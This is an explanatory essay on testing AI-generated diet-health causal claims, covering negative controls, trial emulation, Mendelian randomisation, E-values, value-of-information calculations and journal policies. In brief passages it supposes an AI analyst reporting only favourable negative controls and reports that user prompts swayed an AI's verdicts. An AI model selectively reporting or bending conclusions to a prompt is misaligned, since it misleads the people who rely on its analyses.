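*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective: researchers choose complementary methods in advance and interpret the results together. An AI analyst's registered plan should list the methods, along with the main bias of each and the expected direction of that bias. The report should then give all the results, including those that disagree. If a method finds harm even though the analyst expected it to understate the harm, that result is stronger evidence than findings of harm from two methods expected to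 overstate it.

### Tests that a false claim would fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would probably fail the test if it were false. The table applies this idea to the juice cohort, assuming that the only alternative to a causal effect is the difference in exercise.

| Test | Chance of passing if juice causes diabetes | Chance of passing if inactivity explains the result |
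|---|---|---|
| A second cohort from the same country finds a significant link | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Juice drinkers are not significantly more likely to be hurt in road accidents | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| The link remains significant after adjusting for accurate exercise data | Over 99.9% | 2.5% |
| The link is significant in a country where juice drinkers are as active as other people | Over 99.9% | 2.5% |

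The first two tests do not help decide between the explanations, although listing both would make a report look thorough. The other two are severe, but only for ruling out inactivity as the explanation. If juice drinkers also eat more sweets, the claim could pass both tests and still be false. A test is severe with respect to a particular error, so an AI analyst should name the error that each of its tests could have detected.

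Mayo does not treat severity as the probability that a claim is true. A very implausible claim can pass one severe test by luck, which is why the search of 10,000 food-disease pairs produced so many false findings.

### Negative controls

A negative control repeats the analysis with an exposure or outcome for which a causal effect is implausible. If an association appears anyway, something other than causation is producing it. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of mothers' weight gain in pregnancy and their children's later body fat. Early gain mostly reflects stored fat in the mother, while later gain reflects it less, so if stored fat affects the child's fatness, early gain should predict that fatness better. If the two predict it equally well, a shared cause such as family eating habits is a better explanation. When the control shows a weaker association than the real exposure, the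 size of the control's association gives a rough idea of the bias.

A single control can mislead, so Martijn Schuemie and colleagues proposed in 2014 using dozens of them to recalibrate p-values. A calibrated p-value measures how far a result is from the results that the same data and method give when there is no effect, whereas an ordinary one measures only how far it is from no effect.

Suppose an analyst tests juice against 50 outcomes it can't plausibly cause. The risk ratios average 1.11, and about two-thirds of them fall between 1.00 and 1.22 even after allowing for sampling error. On a logarithmic scale, their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.10. The juice result of 1.20 is 0.18 on that scale, with a standard error of 0.03, so

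z = (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ √(0.10² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.8

The p-value rises from below one in a million to about 0.4. When Schuemie and colleagues applied their method to published drug-safety studies, at least 54% of the results with p below 0.05 were no longer statistically significant.

A control typically fails because it lacks the confounding the analyst is worried about. Inactive people have more diabetes but not more road accidents, so road accidents can't reveal confounding by inactivity in the juice cohort. A control can also wrongly suggest confounding if the exposure does affect it. An AI analyst could easily test hundreds of controls and report only those that showed no association, so it should register its controls in advance too.

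### Target trial emulation

Many observational studies never specify what they are comparing. In target trial emulation, the researcher writes the protocol for the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, what each group does, when follow-up starts and how long it lasts. They then reproduce each part as closely as the data allow.

Target trial emulation prevents some serious mistakes. If an analyst counts people as juice drinkers only after they have drunk juice for five years, nobody in that group can have died during those years, so juice will look protective. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish study of when to start dialysis. The study's emulation agreed with the randomised trial, but conventional analyses that mishandled the timing reversed the association.

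The best-known test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, in which researchers used US insurance claims to emulate trials of medicines. Medical Xpress' *Emulation of randomized clinical trials with nonrandomized database analyses* (2023) reports that the final set included 30 completed trials and two still under way. According to an abstract published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, the correlation between the results of the emulations and those of the trials was 0.82 (0.64 to 0.91). The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the data allowed researchers to emulate closely and 0.53 for the other 16.

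The project selected trials that suited the method and split them into two groups of 16 afterwards. But the wider review by Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 106 pairs, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with a close emulation. These results are good evidence that emulation works for many drugs. Harvard Gazette's *Some patients can't wait 15 years* (2026) describes how, when an emulation reproduces a trial, the project's leaders have more reason to trust the same data and design on a question the trial didn't address.

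Neither result is much evidence about diet, because the review excluded lifestyle interventions as too hard to standardise or measure. Pharmacies record the date and dose of a prescription, and researchers can compare the drug with another for the same disease, but no one keeps such records of the juice people drink.

Li, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk under low-fat, Mediterranean, and American Heart Association diets*, emulated the Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with 12,197 Americans from two long-running cohorts. They estimated that 20 years on the Mediterranean diet would lower the risk of cardiovascular disease to 28.2%, from 35.9% on a low-fat diet, a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.70 to 0.91). But after four years their estimated reduction was only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 in the trial. Their version of the diet required one tablespoon of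 olive oil a day instead of four, because Americans use so little, and that may explain part of the gap.

A Spanish cohort seems to match the trial much better, though this support is weaker than the similar hazard ratios suggest. *Mediterranean Diet and Cardiovascular Prevention* reports a hazard ratio of 0.38 (0.16 to 0.91) for the cohort, compared with 0.42 among trial participants who kept to their diets. The cohort's interval is wide enough to be consistent with almost any benefit, and the researchers already knew the trial's result. People who keep to a diet in a trial may also differ from those who don't, so the 0.42 could have some of the same confounding as the cohort estimate. When the trial compared all participants by assigned diet, the hazard ratio was only 0.70.

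Writing a protocol can change an estimate considerably. *Best (but oft forgotten) practices* (Fridén, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes two analyses of heart failure and the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, in the same Swedish cohorts. The conventional analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.83, while the emulation gave a risk ratio of 0.95. The main reason may be that they answered different questions. The conventional analysis compared people with the highest and lowest diet scores, while the emulation compared everyone adopting the diet with everyone eating as usual. Fridén and colleagues also warn that the framework does not by itself deal with unmeasured confounding or errors in measuring diet, so an AI analyst could write a perfect protocol for the juice question and still get 1.20.

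### Mendelian randomisation

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, nearly at random. Mendelian randomisation uses this in place of the random assignment in a trial. For example, some adults carry a variant that lets them digest the sugar in milk. They drink more milk on average than people without the variant, but their exercise and income shouldn't differ much. If the variant adds half a glass a day and raises the risk of some disease by 1%, the estimated effect of milk is about 2% per daily glass.

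This works only if the variant changes the exposure, has no common cause with the disease, and affects the disease only through the exposure. The milk variant is much more common in northern Europe than in the south, so a study that mixes the two regions may mistake other regional differences for an effect of milk. The last condition usually causes the most trouble because genes often have several effects. Variants linked to eating cheese, for instance, may act through body weight or education, which change what people eat and how they report it.

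Most current studies use a two-sample version, which takes the variant's effect on the exposure from one study and its effect on the disease from another. Anyone can download these results, so the calculation can take minutes. Spick and colleagues counted 5.5 times as many papers using FinnGen, a Finnish genetic study, in 2025 as in 2022. The share of those papers with "causal" in the title rose from 17% to 31%. This growth alone doesn't show that the papers are bad, but Spick and colleagues describe poor use of the two-sample method as a worrying trend.

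Because these studies are easy to run, they also bring back the problem of large searches. The method avoids most confounding but still produces false positives by chance. A careful study explains how each variant affects the exposure and tests whether different variants give the same answer. A template can automate the test, but the explanation is hard to write without knowing the biology.

### Sibling comparisons

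Children in the same family share parents, a neighbourhood and usually an income. If one child was breastfed and the other was not, comparing them removes the influence of everything they share. When Cynthia Colen and David Ramey compared American siblings this way in 2014, most of the apparent long-term benefits of breastfeeding became much smaller and were no longer statistically significant.

But parents have reasons for treating siblings differently. A mother may stop breastfeeding a baby who is ill, for example, and such reasons matter more when they are the only source of differences between siblings' treatment. Lawlor and colleagues warn that measurement error and confounding by factors siblings don't share both produce more bias in sibling studies than in ordinary ones.

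Suppose 60% of the variation in scores on a diet questionnaire reflects real differences and 40% is random error. An ordinary study would recover about 60% of a true effect on a continuous outcome such as blood pressure. When an analyst compares siblings whose true diets have a correlation of 0.5, half of the real variation disappears but all of the error remains. Only 43% of the remaining variation is real, so the estimate shrinks further towards zero. A smaller effect among siblings may therefore mean that family background was confounding the original result, or just that the questionnaire measured diet poorly.

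### The confounding E-value

The confounding E-value is the strength an unmeasured confounder would need to explain away an observed association. For a risk ratio above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the juice result, the E-value is 1.2 + √0.24, or 1.69. A confounder could explain the whole association if it were 1.69 times as common among juice drinkers and multiplied the risk of diabetes by 1.69. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.13, the E-value is 1.51.

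Inactivity in the juice example is twice as common among juice drinkers and doubles the risk, so it easily exceeds the 1.69 threshold. The gap between 1.69 and 1.20 is therefore not very reassuring. The 1.69 minimum also applies only if every juice drinker has the confounder, and a more realistic confounder has to be stronger.

The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it cannot test whether a result is causal. A risk ratio of 1.20 has an E-value of 1.69 whether the result is causal or confounded. The E-value also does not account for bad measurement or selective reporting. It becomes useful when the analyst compares it with a real confounder, as in the statement about juice, where the confounder was exercise. Software can add an E-value to every paper in a mass-produced series without anyone making that comparison.

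### What a second cohort can test: the MYTH diet

*A machine learning-derived dietary pattern for aging* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 191,689 UK Biobank participants to build a diet score called MYTH ("Machine-learning YouTHful"). The researchers tested many foods and found 18 food groups associated with death from aging-related causes. A machine-learning model then ranked the foods by how well they predicted death, and the researchers combined ten components into a score from 0 to 10.

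*A machine-learning diet score identifies eating patterns associated with lower aging-related mortality* (Hannia, 2026) reports results from a validation subset of UK Biobank and from a second cohort, NHANES. Compared with the quarter of people with the lowest scores, the quarter with the highest had a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.75 to 0.84) in UK Biobank and 0.68 (0.58 to 0.80) in NHANES. The paper also reports that the score performed about as well as established diet scores, but not consistently better.

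A search through many foods can find a combination that predicts death in UK Biobank by luck. NHANES provides a severe test for this error, because a lucky combination should fail among Americans whose data weren't used to choose it. MYTH predicted death there too, and the association was even stronger, although the difference could easily be chance. This is better evidence than most automated searches can offer, and it makes the association very unlikely to be a fluke of one dataset.

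But people who eat this way are probably richer and more active in both countries, so the score would predict survival in both even if the diet had no effect on aging. The validation therefore barely tests whether eating this way makes people live longer. *Healthy Eating Index, Epigenetic Age Acceleration and Mortality Risk in US Adults* reports that some of its results on diet and mortality weakened after accounting for physical activity, which Beydoun, Fanelli Kuczmarski and colleagues saw as a sign of residual confounding.

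Machine learning may make the confounding worse. The model ranks foods by how well they predict death, so a food that rich people eat a lot of can rank highly even if it has no effect on mortality. Adjusting for income and exercise helps only to the extent that the researchers measured them well.

Miao, Li and colleagues also report that blood proteins and fats "partly mediated" the diet's protective effects, and that people with higher scores had lower risks of 15 diseases. These results rest on the same kind of observational comparison, so they are not independent confirmation. Exercise also changes blood fats and prevents many diseases, so it could confound these results too. The E-values for the two hazard ratios are about 1.85 and 2.30, so a single confounder would have to be fairly strong to fully explain the associations, though several weaker ones could do so together.

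The same method is already used for other diseases. *Machine learning‐assisted optimizing dietary intervention against dementia risk* (Yu, 2025) describes a score built from eight food groups with data on 185,012 UK Biobank participants, then checked in three other cohorts. Those cohorts may share the same confounding. For MYTH, a more informative next step than testing another cohort would be to assign a few hundred people to the diet for several months and see whether their blood proteins change as predicted. That trial could show that the proposed mechanism is wrong, though it couldn't show that anyone lives longer.

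### Testing the AI system instead of the claim

When nobody can check a claim directly, it helps to know how the AI analyst performs on questions with known answers. It can be tested on scrambled data, where the right answer is always "no effect". POPPER did well on such data, but the agents with opposing personas did not. Scrambling also removes confounding, so an analyst that treats every real association as a cause can still pass this test.

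Planted effects are a better test of causal reasoning. A tester keeps the real records on age, diet and income but generates the diagnoses from a formula, and so knows the true effect of each food. In the formula, some foods affect disease, and others are associated with it only through a confounder. The analyst has to say which foods affect disease, with a probability for each. If the confounder is in the data, a good analyst should find it and adjust for it.

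The tester can also hide the confounder and create two datasets that no analyst can tell apart, one in which juice causes diabetes and one in which it doesn't. A system that reports with 90% confidence that juice is a cause in both is overconfident, and the tester can show this without waiting ten years. Planted effects are a limited test because the tester has to invent the confounding, and real confounding may be messier.

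Some randomised trials also contain confounded observational data, so a tester can check a causal estimate from those data against the randomised result. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (Bolland, Grey and colleagues, 2015) used a trial that assigned 36,282 women to calcium and vitamin D or a placebo but let them take their own supplements as well. The randomised comparison was between women assigned to the pills and women assigned to the placebo, among those who took no supplements of their own. The observational comparison was between women in the placebo group who chose to take supplements and those who did not. A tester could give an AI analyst only the placebo group's data and ask it to predict the randomised result. The analyst may have read the published result, though, so a trial whose results have not been released would be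 better.

A sealed prediction avoids that problem. The system registers its forecast before anyone knows the trial's result, and the forecast stays sealed until the result is reported. Even without AI, researchers have only begun to do this. RCT-DUPLICATE aimed to predict the results of seven ongoing trials, but the final set included only two (Wang 2023, *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Non-randomized Real-world Evidence Studies*). In the review of 106 pairs, all the emulations came after the trial results were published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration.

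Observational studies may match trial results more closely when researchers already know those results. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the observational studies appeared before the trials and overestimated the treatments' mortality benefits by 31% on average (3% to 65%). Those studies weren't formal emulations, so worse design could also explain the overestimates.

The closest results for AI come from SciPredict, where models from late 2025 were usually wrong about new laboratory experiments. Newer AI analysts might do much better on diet trials.

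It would take about 40 trials to distinguish a system that correctly predicts the direction of 70% of trials from one that guesses. Few diet trials count deaths or heart attacks, but many measure blood pressure or cholesterol within weeks. As with calibration on short-term claims, failure to predict these short-term results would be more informative than success.

### Coffee and mortality

Suppose an AI analyst reports that coffee makes people live longer. The first step in testing this claim is to choose an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. One choice is the death rate over 13 years if all adults in their fifties and sixties drank four cups a day, divided by the rate if they all drank none.

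In one of the largest studies, published in 2012, Neal Freedman and colleagues followed about 400,000 Americans. Men who drank four or five cups of coffee a day had a hazard ratio for death of 0.88 (0.84 to 0.93) compared with men who drank none, and for women the ratio was 0.84. If the matched trials and cohorts are a fair guide, there is a true benefit of some size in about 71% of cases where a cohort reports 0.88. This estimate is only a starting point, because most of the matched pairs concerned vitamins and minerals.

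Studies of other cohorts have found similar associations. Such results are likely whether coffee prolongs life or healthier people drink more of it, so they hardly change the probability that the association is causal.

A negative control is more informative. In Freedman's study, coffee drinkers were also less likely to die from injuries and accidents. Coffee may prevent some accidents by keeping drivers awake, but the result also suggests that coffee drinkers differed from other people in ways the study did not capture. If this result is twice as likely when confounding explains the whole association as when coffee helps, the probability that coffee helps falls to 55%.

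Smoking is a reason to raise the probability again slightly. Coffee drinkers smoked more, and before the researchers adjusted for smoking, they had a higher death rate than people who drank no coffee. If the data on smoking were imperfect, the adjusted result would still attribute some of its harm to coffee, so the true benefit could be larger than 12%. But illness can make coffee look more beneficial than it is, because people who feel unwell may give up coffee and then die sooner. If smoking has a slightly larger effect on the result than illness does, multiplying the odds by 1.2 brings the probability to about 60%.

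The E-value for 0.88 is 1.53, calculated from the inverse of the ratio because it is below 1. Poor health could easily be that much more common among people who avoid coffee, and it raises the risk of death by much more than half. This calculation is a reminder of what could be wrong, but it is not another reason to lower the figure.

Target trial emulation is less useful here. Fridén and colleagues list an emulation in American nurses in which drinking more coffee slightly lowered the 24-year risk of type 2 diabetes (risk ratio 0.97, 0.94 to 1.00). That supports one way coffee might prolong life, but the effect is small and the nurses' data could have similar confounding.

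Genetic studies should change the probability of the claim very little, although they seem to contradict it. In 2016, Ask Tybjærg Nordestgaard and Børge Nordestgaard reported that death rates did not clearly differ between Danes with and without variants linked to drinking more coffee. But if carriers drink 0.3 cups a day more, and four cups a day reduce the death rate by 12%, the extra coffee would reduce it by only about 1%, and a study would need around 340,000 deaths to detect that reliably. The variants also seem to act partly by speeding up the breakdown of caffeine, so carriers may drink more coffee and still have less caffeine in their blood.

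That leaves a probability of about 60% that coffee lowers the death rate at all, and about 50% that it does so by at least 5%. Both figures depend heavily on how much weight the accident evidence deserves. Someone who thinks coffee prevents accidents would ignore that evidence and end up at 75%. Someone who thinks the accident result is four times as likely under confounding would end up at 43%. A trial could narrow this range, but it would need about 15,000 people to drink either four cups a day or none for 13 years.

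## Deciding which findings to test and which to act on

Someone who already enjoys coffee can act on a 60% chance that it lowers the death rate, since they lose nothing by drinking it. A health ministry thinking of urging millions of people to start drinking coffee would want better evidence. The two could agree on the probability and still be right to act differently.

Philosophers describe this as the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Believing a claim means having some degree of confidence that it is true, while accepting it means treating it as true when making a decision. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that every lane will be full of lorries without believing it will ever happen. A surgeon may firmly believe that no sponge is left inside the patient but not accept it without counting the sponges again before closing.

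### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the evidence a scientist needs depends on the cost of being wrong:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
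4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner pointed out that we need far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Step 4 can be made exact. If acting on a false claim costs a, and failing to act on a true one costs b, then acting is better on average when the probability of the claim is above

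a ÷ (a + b)

Take the 70% probability that juice causes diabetes. Someone might think giving up juice for nothing would be a tenth as bad as continuing to drink something harmful. Their threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so they should give it up. A government might think taxing juice for nothing would be three times as bad as failing to tax a real hazard. Its threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, so it should wait.

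Richard Jeffrey rejected step 1 in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The juice example shows why this view is attractive, since the same claim informs many decisions and no single threshold suits them all.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 70% has still judged the evidence good enough to accept that figure. Jeffrey could answer that being 70% confident of something doesn't require accepting a second hypothesis about one's confidence. That seems right, but it doesn't address the choices a scientist makes before calculating the number. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed studies of dioxin in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed cancer. Counting more of them as cancer makes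 dioxin look more dangerous, and the pathologists have to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability.

Jeffrey's role of reporting probabilities rather than verdicts suits an AI analyst's final report. The analyst can't know everyone who will read the report or how a mistake would harm them. A user's prompt can also change the verdict while barely changing the estimates, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found with Claude Code. But the role requires reliable probabilities, and no AI system has a track record on the long-term effects of diet.

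Rudner's argument is harder to avoid within the analysis itself, because an agent has to make many choices like whether a participant with one high blood sugar reading and no diagnosis counts as diabetic. The people who commission the work should therefore say in the registered plan whether a missed hazard or a false alarm would be worse. They should also set the evidence threshold for any agent that can decide on its own to spend money on follow-up experiments. POPPER, for example, declares a claim supported when its evidence reaches a fixed total, so it applies the same standard to claims about drugs and claims about belt buckles unless somebody changes that total.

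### What a trial is worth

Suppose AI analysts have produced 500 claims about diet, each with a probability, and a health agency can pay for three trials. A trial helps the agency only if the result could change what it does, so the three most probable claims aren't necessarily the best ones to test, even though their trials are the most likely to succeed. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the information than without it.

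Here are two invented claims from the list. The agency could run a national programme based on either one. Benefits and costs are measured in healthy years of life. A programme's cost is the number of healthy years the same money would buy elsewhere.

| | Eating oats prevents heart attacks | Eating fermented vegetables prevents strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true | 95% | 30% |
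| Benefit of the programme if true | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of the programme | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Average net result of running it now | +8,500 | −1,000 |
| Best decision without a trial | Run it | Don't run it |

A perfect trial of oats would save the agency 1,000 years in the 5% of cases where the claim is false, so it is worth 50 years on average. A perfect trial of fermented vegetables has a 30% chance of leading to a programme with a net gain of 6,000 years, so it is worth 1,800 years on average.

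Real trials make mistakes. Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 2.5% chance if it is false. For the vegetables, the calculation is

0.30 × 0.80 × 6,000 − 0.70 × 0.025 × 4,000 = 1,440 − 70 = 1,370

The oats claim is the most probable, and a negative trial result would lower its probability from 95% to about 80%. The oats programme is worth running whenever the probability is above 10%, so the agency would run it whatever the trial found, and the trial has no value for this decision.

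Testing very unlikely claims isn't worthwhile either. If the vegetable claim had a 1% probability of being true, a positive trial would raise that to only 24%, short of the 40% needed to justify the programme. With these costs, a trial is worth most when the probability is 40%, and nothing when it is below about 2% or above about 76%.

The choice between the two trials doesn't require well-calibrated probabilities. If the AI system's 95% probability for the oats claim should have been 40%, a negative trial would lower that probability to 12%, and the agency would still run the programme. If its 30% for the vegetables claim should have been 10%, that trial would still be worth 390 years.

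A better reason to test a probable claim is that acting on it might do harm as well as waste money. The oats trial would be worthwhile if running the programme on a false claim lost more than about 35,000 healthy years instead of 1,000. An agency that counted only the price of beta-carotene pills would have seen little reason to run the trials that revealed their harm to smokers.

The agency also has to subtract the cost of each trial and allow for delay. If the vegetable programme would otherwise run for 30 years and the trial takes ten, the trial's value falls by a third, to about 910 years. The agency can then rank all 500 claims by the remaining value. It should also look for cheaper studies that would help test many claims at once. If 60 of the claims come from a cohort with no data on exercise, measuring exercise in a few thousand of its members might improve more decisions than any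 of the three trials.

### What journals and data owners have changed

Most AI-generated findings will never be tested in a trial, but many will reach a journal. Since 2025, several publishers have made it harder to publish papers based only on open health data.

Frontiers was among the first publishers to require independent validation, starting in July 2024 with papers using Mendelian randomisation and extending the rule in May 2025 to all studies of health datasets. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) describes this rule and a stricter one at *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*. In 2024, that journal published 174 papers, nearly 60% of its output, that searched FAERS, a US database of voluntary side-effect reports, for links between drugs and particular problems. In late July 2025 it stopped considering such studies unless its editors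 had invited them.

The *Journal of Global Health* instead requires authors to make five declarations from July 2025, set out in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025). Authors must list their similar papers from the past three years, explain what is original in the new one, and cite other work on the same question in the same dataset. They must also say how they dealt with multiple testing and what they used AI chatbots for.

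PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, announced its policy in September 2025. Its public post is mild and mentions common standards for the research question and the age of the data. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025), an editorial published that December, is much blunter. It states that PLOS journals will automatically reject these manuscripts unless the researchers validate the results, for example with an experiment. It also advises researchers to choose a question before a dataset, preregister the analysis, and cover all relevant exposures or outcomes to limit selective reporting.

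The owners of the data have changed less. On 26 January 2026, the US agency that runs NHANES responded to the surge of papers by saying that it will keep the data public, as a 2018 law requires by default, and that analysts and the institutions that publish their work are responsible for scientific integrity (NCHS, 2026). It also gave editors a list of technical errors to look for. For example, NHANES recruits people in geographical clusters, and an analysis that ignores this makes results look more precise than they are. An editor could have an AI agent check every submission for this error.

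UK Biobank already required researchers to apply, state their aims and quote an application number in their papers. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, checked 321 papers on topics that attract formulaic research. They found no valid application number for 7% of the papers, and 25% departed substantially from the aims on UK Biobank's website. That second share rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. UK Biobank may have approved some of these changes, but it doesn't publish the variations it approves, so outsiders can't use the stated aims to detect a hypothesis that somebody invented after seeing the results.

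Access to UK Biobank is now far more restricted, for a different reason. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports that UK Biobank suspended access in April 2026 after a breach by researchers led to participants' data being listed for sale. That summer it was still not accepting new projects and hoped to reopen applications in late 2026. Any fall in UK Biobank papers after the suspension will be poor evidence about the effect of the journals' policies.

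### Have the new rules worked?

The clearest figures come from *Frontiers in Pharmacology*, which published more than 120 FAERS studies in 2024. It rejected 739 submissions between July 2024 and September 2025, and by the end of that period had published only nine since updating its guidelines in 2025. The effect on this one journal looks large, even though the nine were published over only a few months.

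It is much less clear that the rules reduced the total. Retraction Watch reports about 600 FAERS studies in 2024 and more in the first eight and a half months of 2025. Some of those papers were probably in press before the rules changed, and others may have gone to less demanding journals. Publication delays also affect the 2025 totals that Spick and colleagues collected for nine datasets, and they note that the policies may change what authors do later. Chenette (2026) says in *Twenty years of PLOS One* that the journal's new integrity policies have increased rejections, but gives no figure for database studies.

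These figures don't show whether the papers that still get published are more often right. A validation rule should remove many flukes but few confounded results, because confounded results usually recur in a second dataset. PLOS's rule could be a stronger filter when authors meet it with a randomised experiment.

### The dispute over friction

Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, argue that publishing has become too easy. When a manuscript takes almost no time to produce, peer review is the slowest step, so they want journals to add obstacles there that specifically hinder formulaic papers. They recommend in-house statistical reviewers and standard rejection letters that let editors reject papers as quickly as authors submit them. They also recommend that authors analyse the full dataset unless they can justify using only part of it, and that data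 providers issue traceable access keys.

Spick and colleagues would go further by controlling access to some datasets and making preregistration compulsory. They also float the more radical idea of treating any simple association in an open dataset as already available online and therefore not worth a paper. That fits well with publishing all the associations together, as Patel and colleagues did for NHANES, and readers would lose very little.

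Byrne and Stender acknowledge that paper mills can adapt to new requirements and that these requirements might also hurt good research. Both problems are serious when the requirement is paperwork. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can produce the explanations that the *Journal of Global Health* asks for. A careful researcher might spend a day on the five declarations and a paper mill less than a minute, so the rule could burden honest authors more than paper mills. A requirement to register a plan before receiving the data is harder to get around if the data are not already public.

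Blanket bans can also block useful work. Retraction Watch quotes an estimate by Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who criticizes the flood of FAERS papers, that 60% to 70% of label changes for marketed drugs come from databases like FAERS. One analysis of such data linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, and later studies supported the link.

The same open data and software also make bad papers easier to catch. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that shared data let journals and outside watchdogs find inconsistencies and implausible patterns. For example, because anyone can look up which years of NHANES data exist, Suchak and colleagues could show that papers had left some out. At under $2 for each agent-run analysis, a journal could also order 50 alternative analyses of a submission for less than $100, which is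 much harder to arrange when the data are not shared.

Restricting access also makes research less fair. Rudan and colleagues value open datasets partly because they let young researchers in poorer countries work independently without leaving home. They also worry, reasonably, that these researchers may come to depend on data from rich countries and neglect local health problems.

However, easy checks help only if somebody runs them and acts on the results. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* looked for the common error of treating overlapping tests of a model as independent. The error was about as common in journals with strict policies as in lax ones. Sharing data made no detectable difference either, though that comparison is weak because only 16 of the studies shared neither data nor code. Journals also don't reliably correct the errors that readers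 find. Suchak and colleagues cite a study of papers with serious problems, most of which received no correction.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Lumbard and Routledge also signed the PLOS editorial announcing automatic rejection. Journals can set strict standards for what they publish while datasets stay open. The two sides disagree about whether to restrict access to the data and how reviewers should use their time.

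Better evidence could settle much of this. Because publishers introduced their rules at different times, researchers could compare journals before and after each change. The case for friction would be stronger if formulaic papers became rarer across all journals instead of moving between them, and if the findings that still passed screening held up more often in new data or trials. It would be weaker if experts who read a random sample of the automatic rejections, without knowing the verdicts, found that many deserved review.

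A journal could test the case for inexpensive checking by having an AI rerun the code on the data for a random half of its database submissions. If editors caught many more of the serious errors in that half than in the other, with few false alarms, and corrected or rejected the affected papers, restricting the data would be harder to justify. If they mostly ignored the warnings, or the volume of papers still overwhelmed them, Byrne and Stender's case for restricting the data would be stronger.
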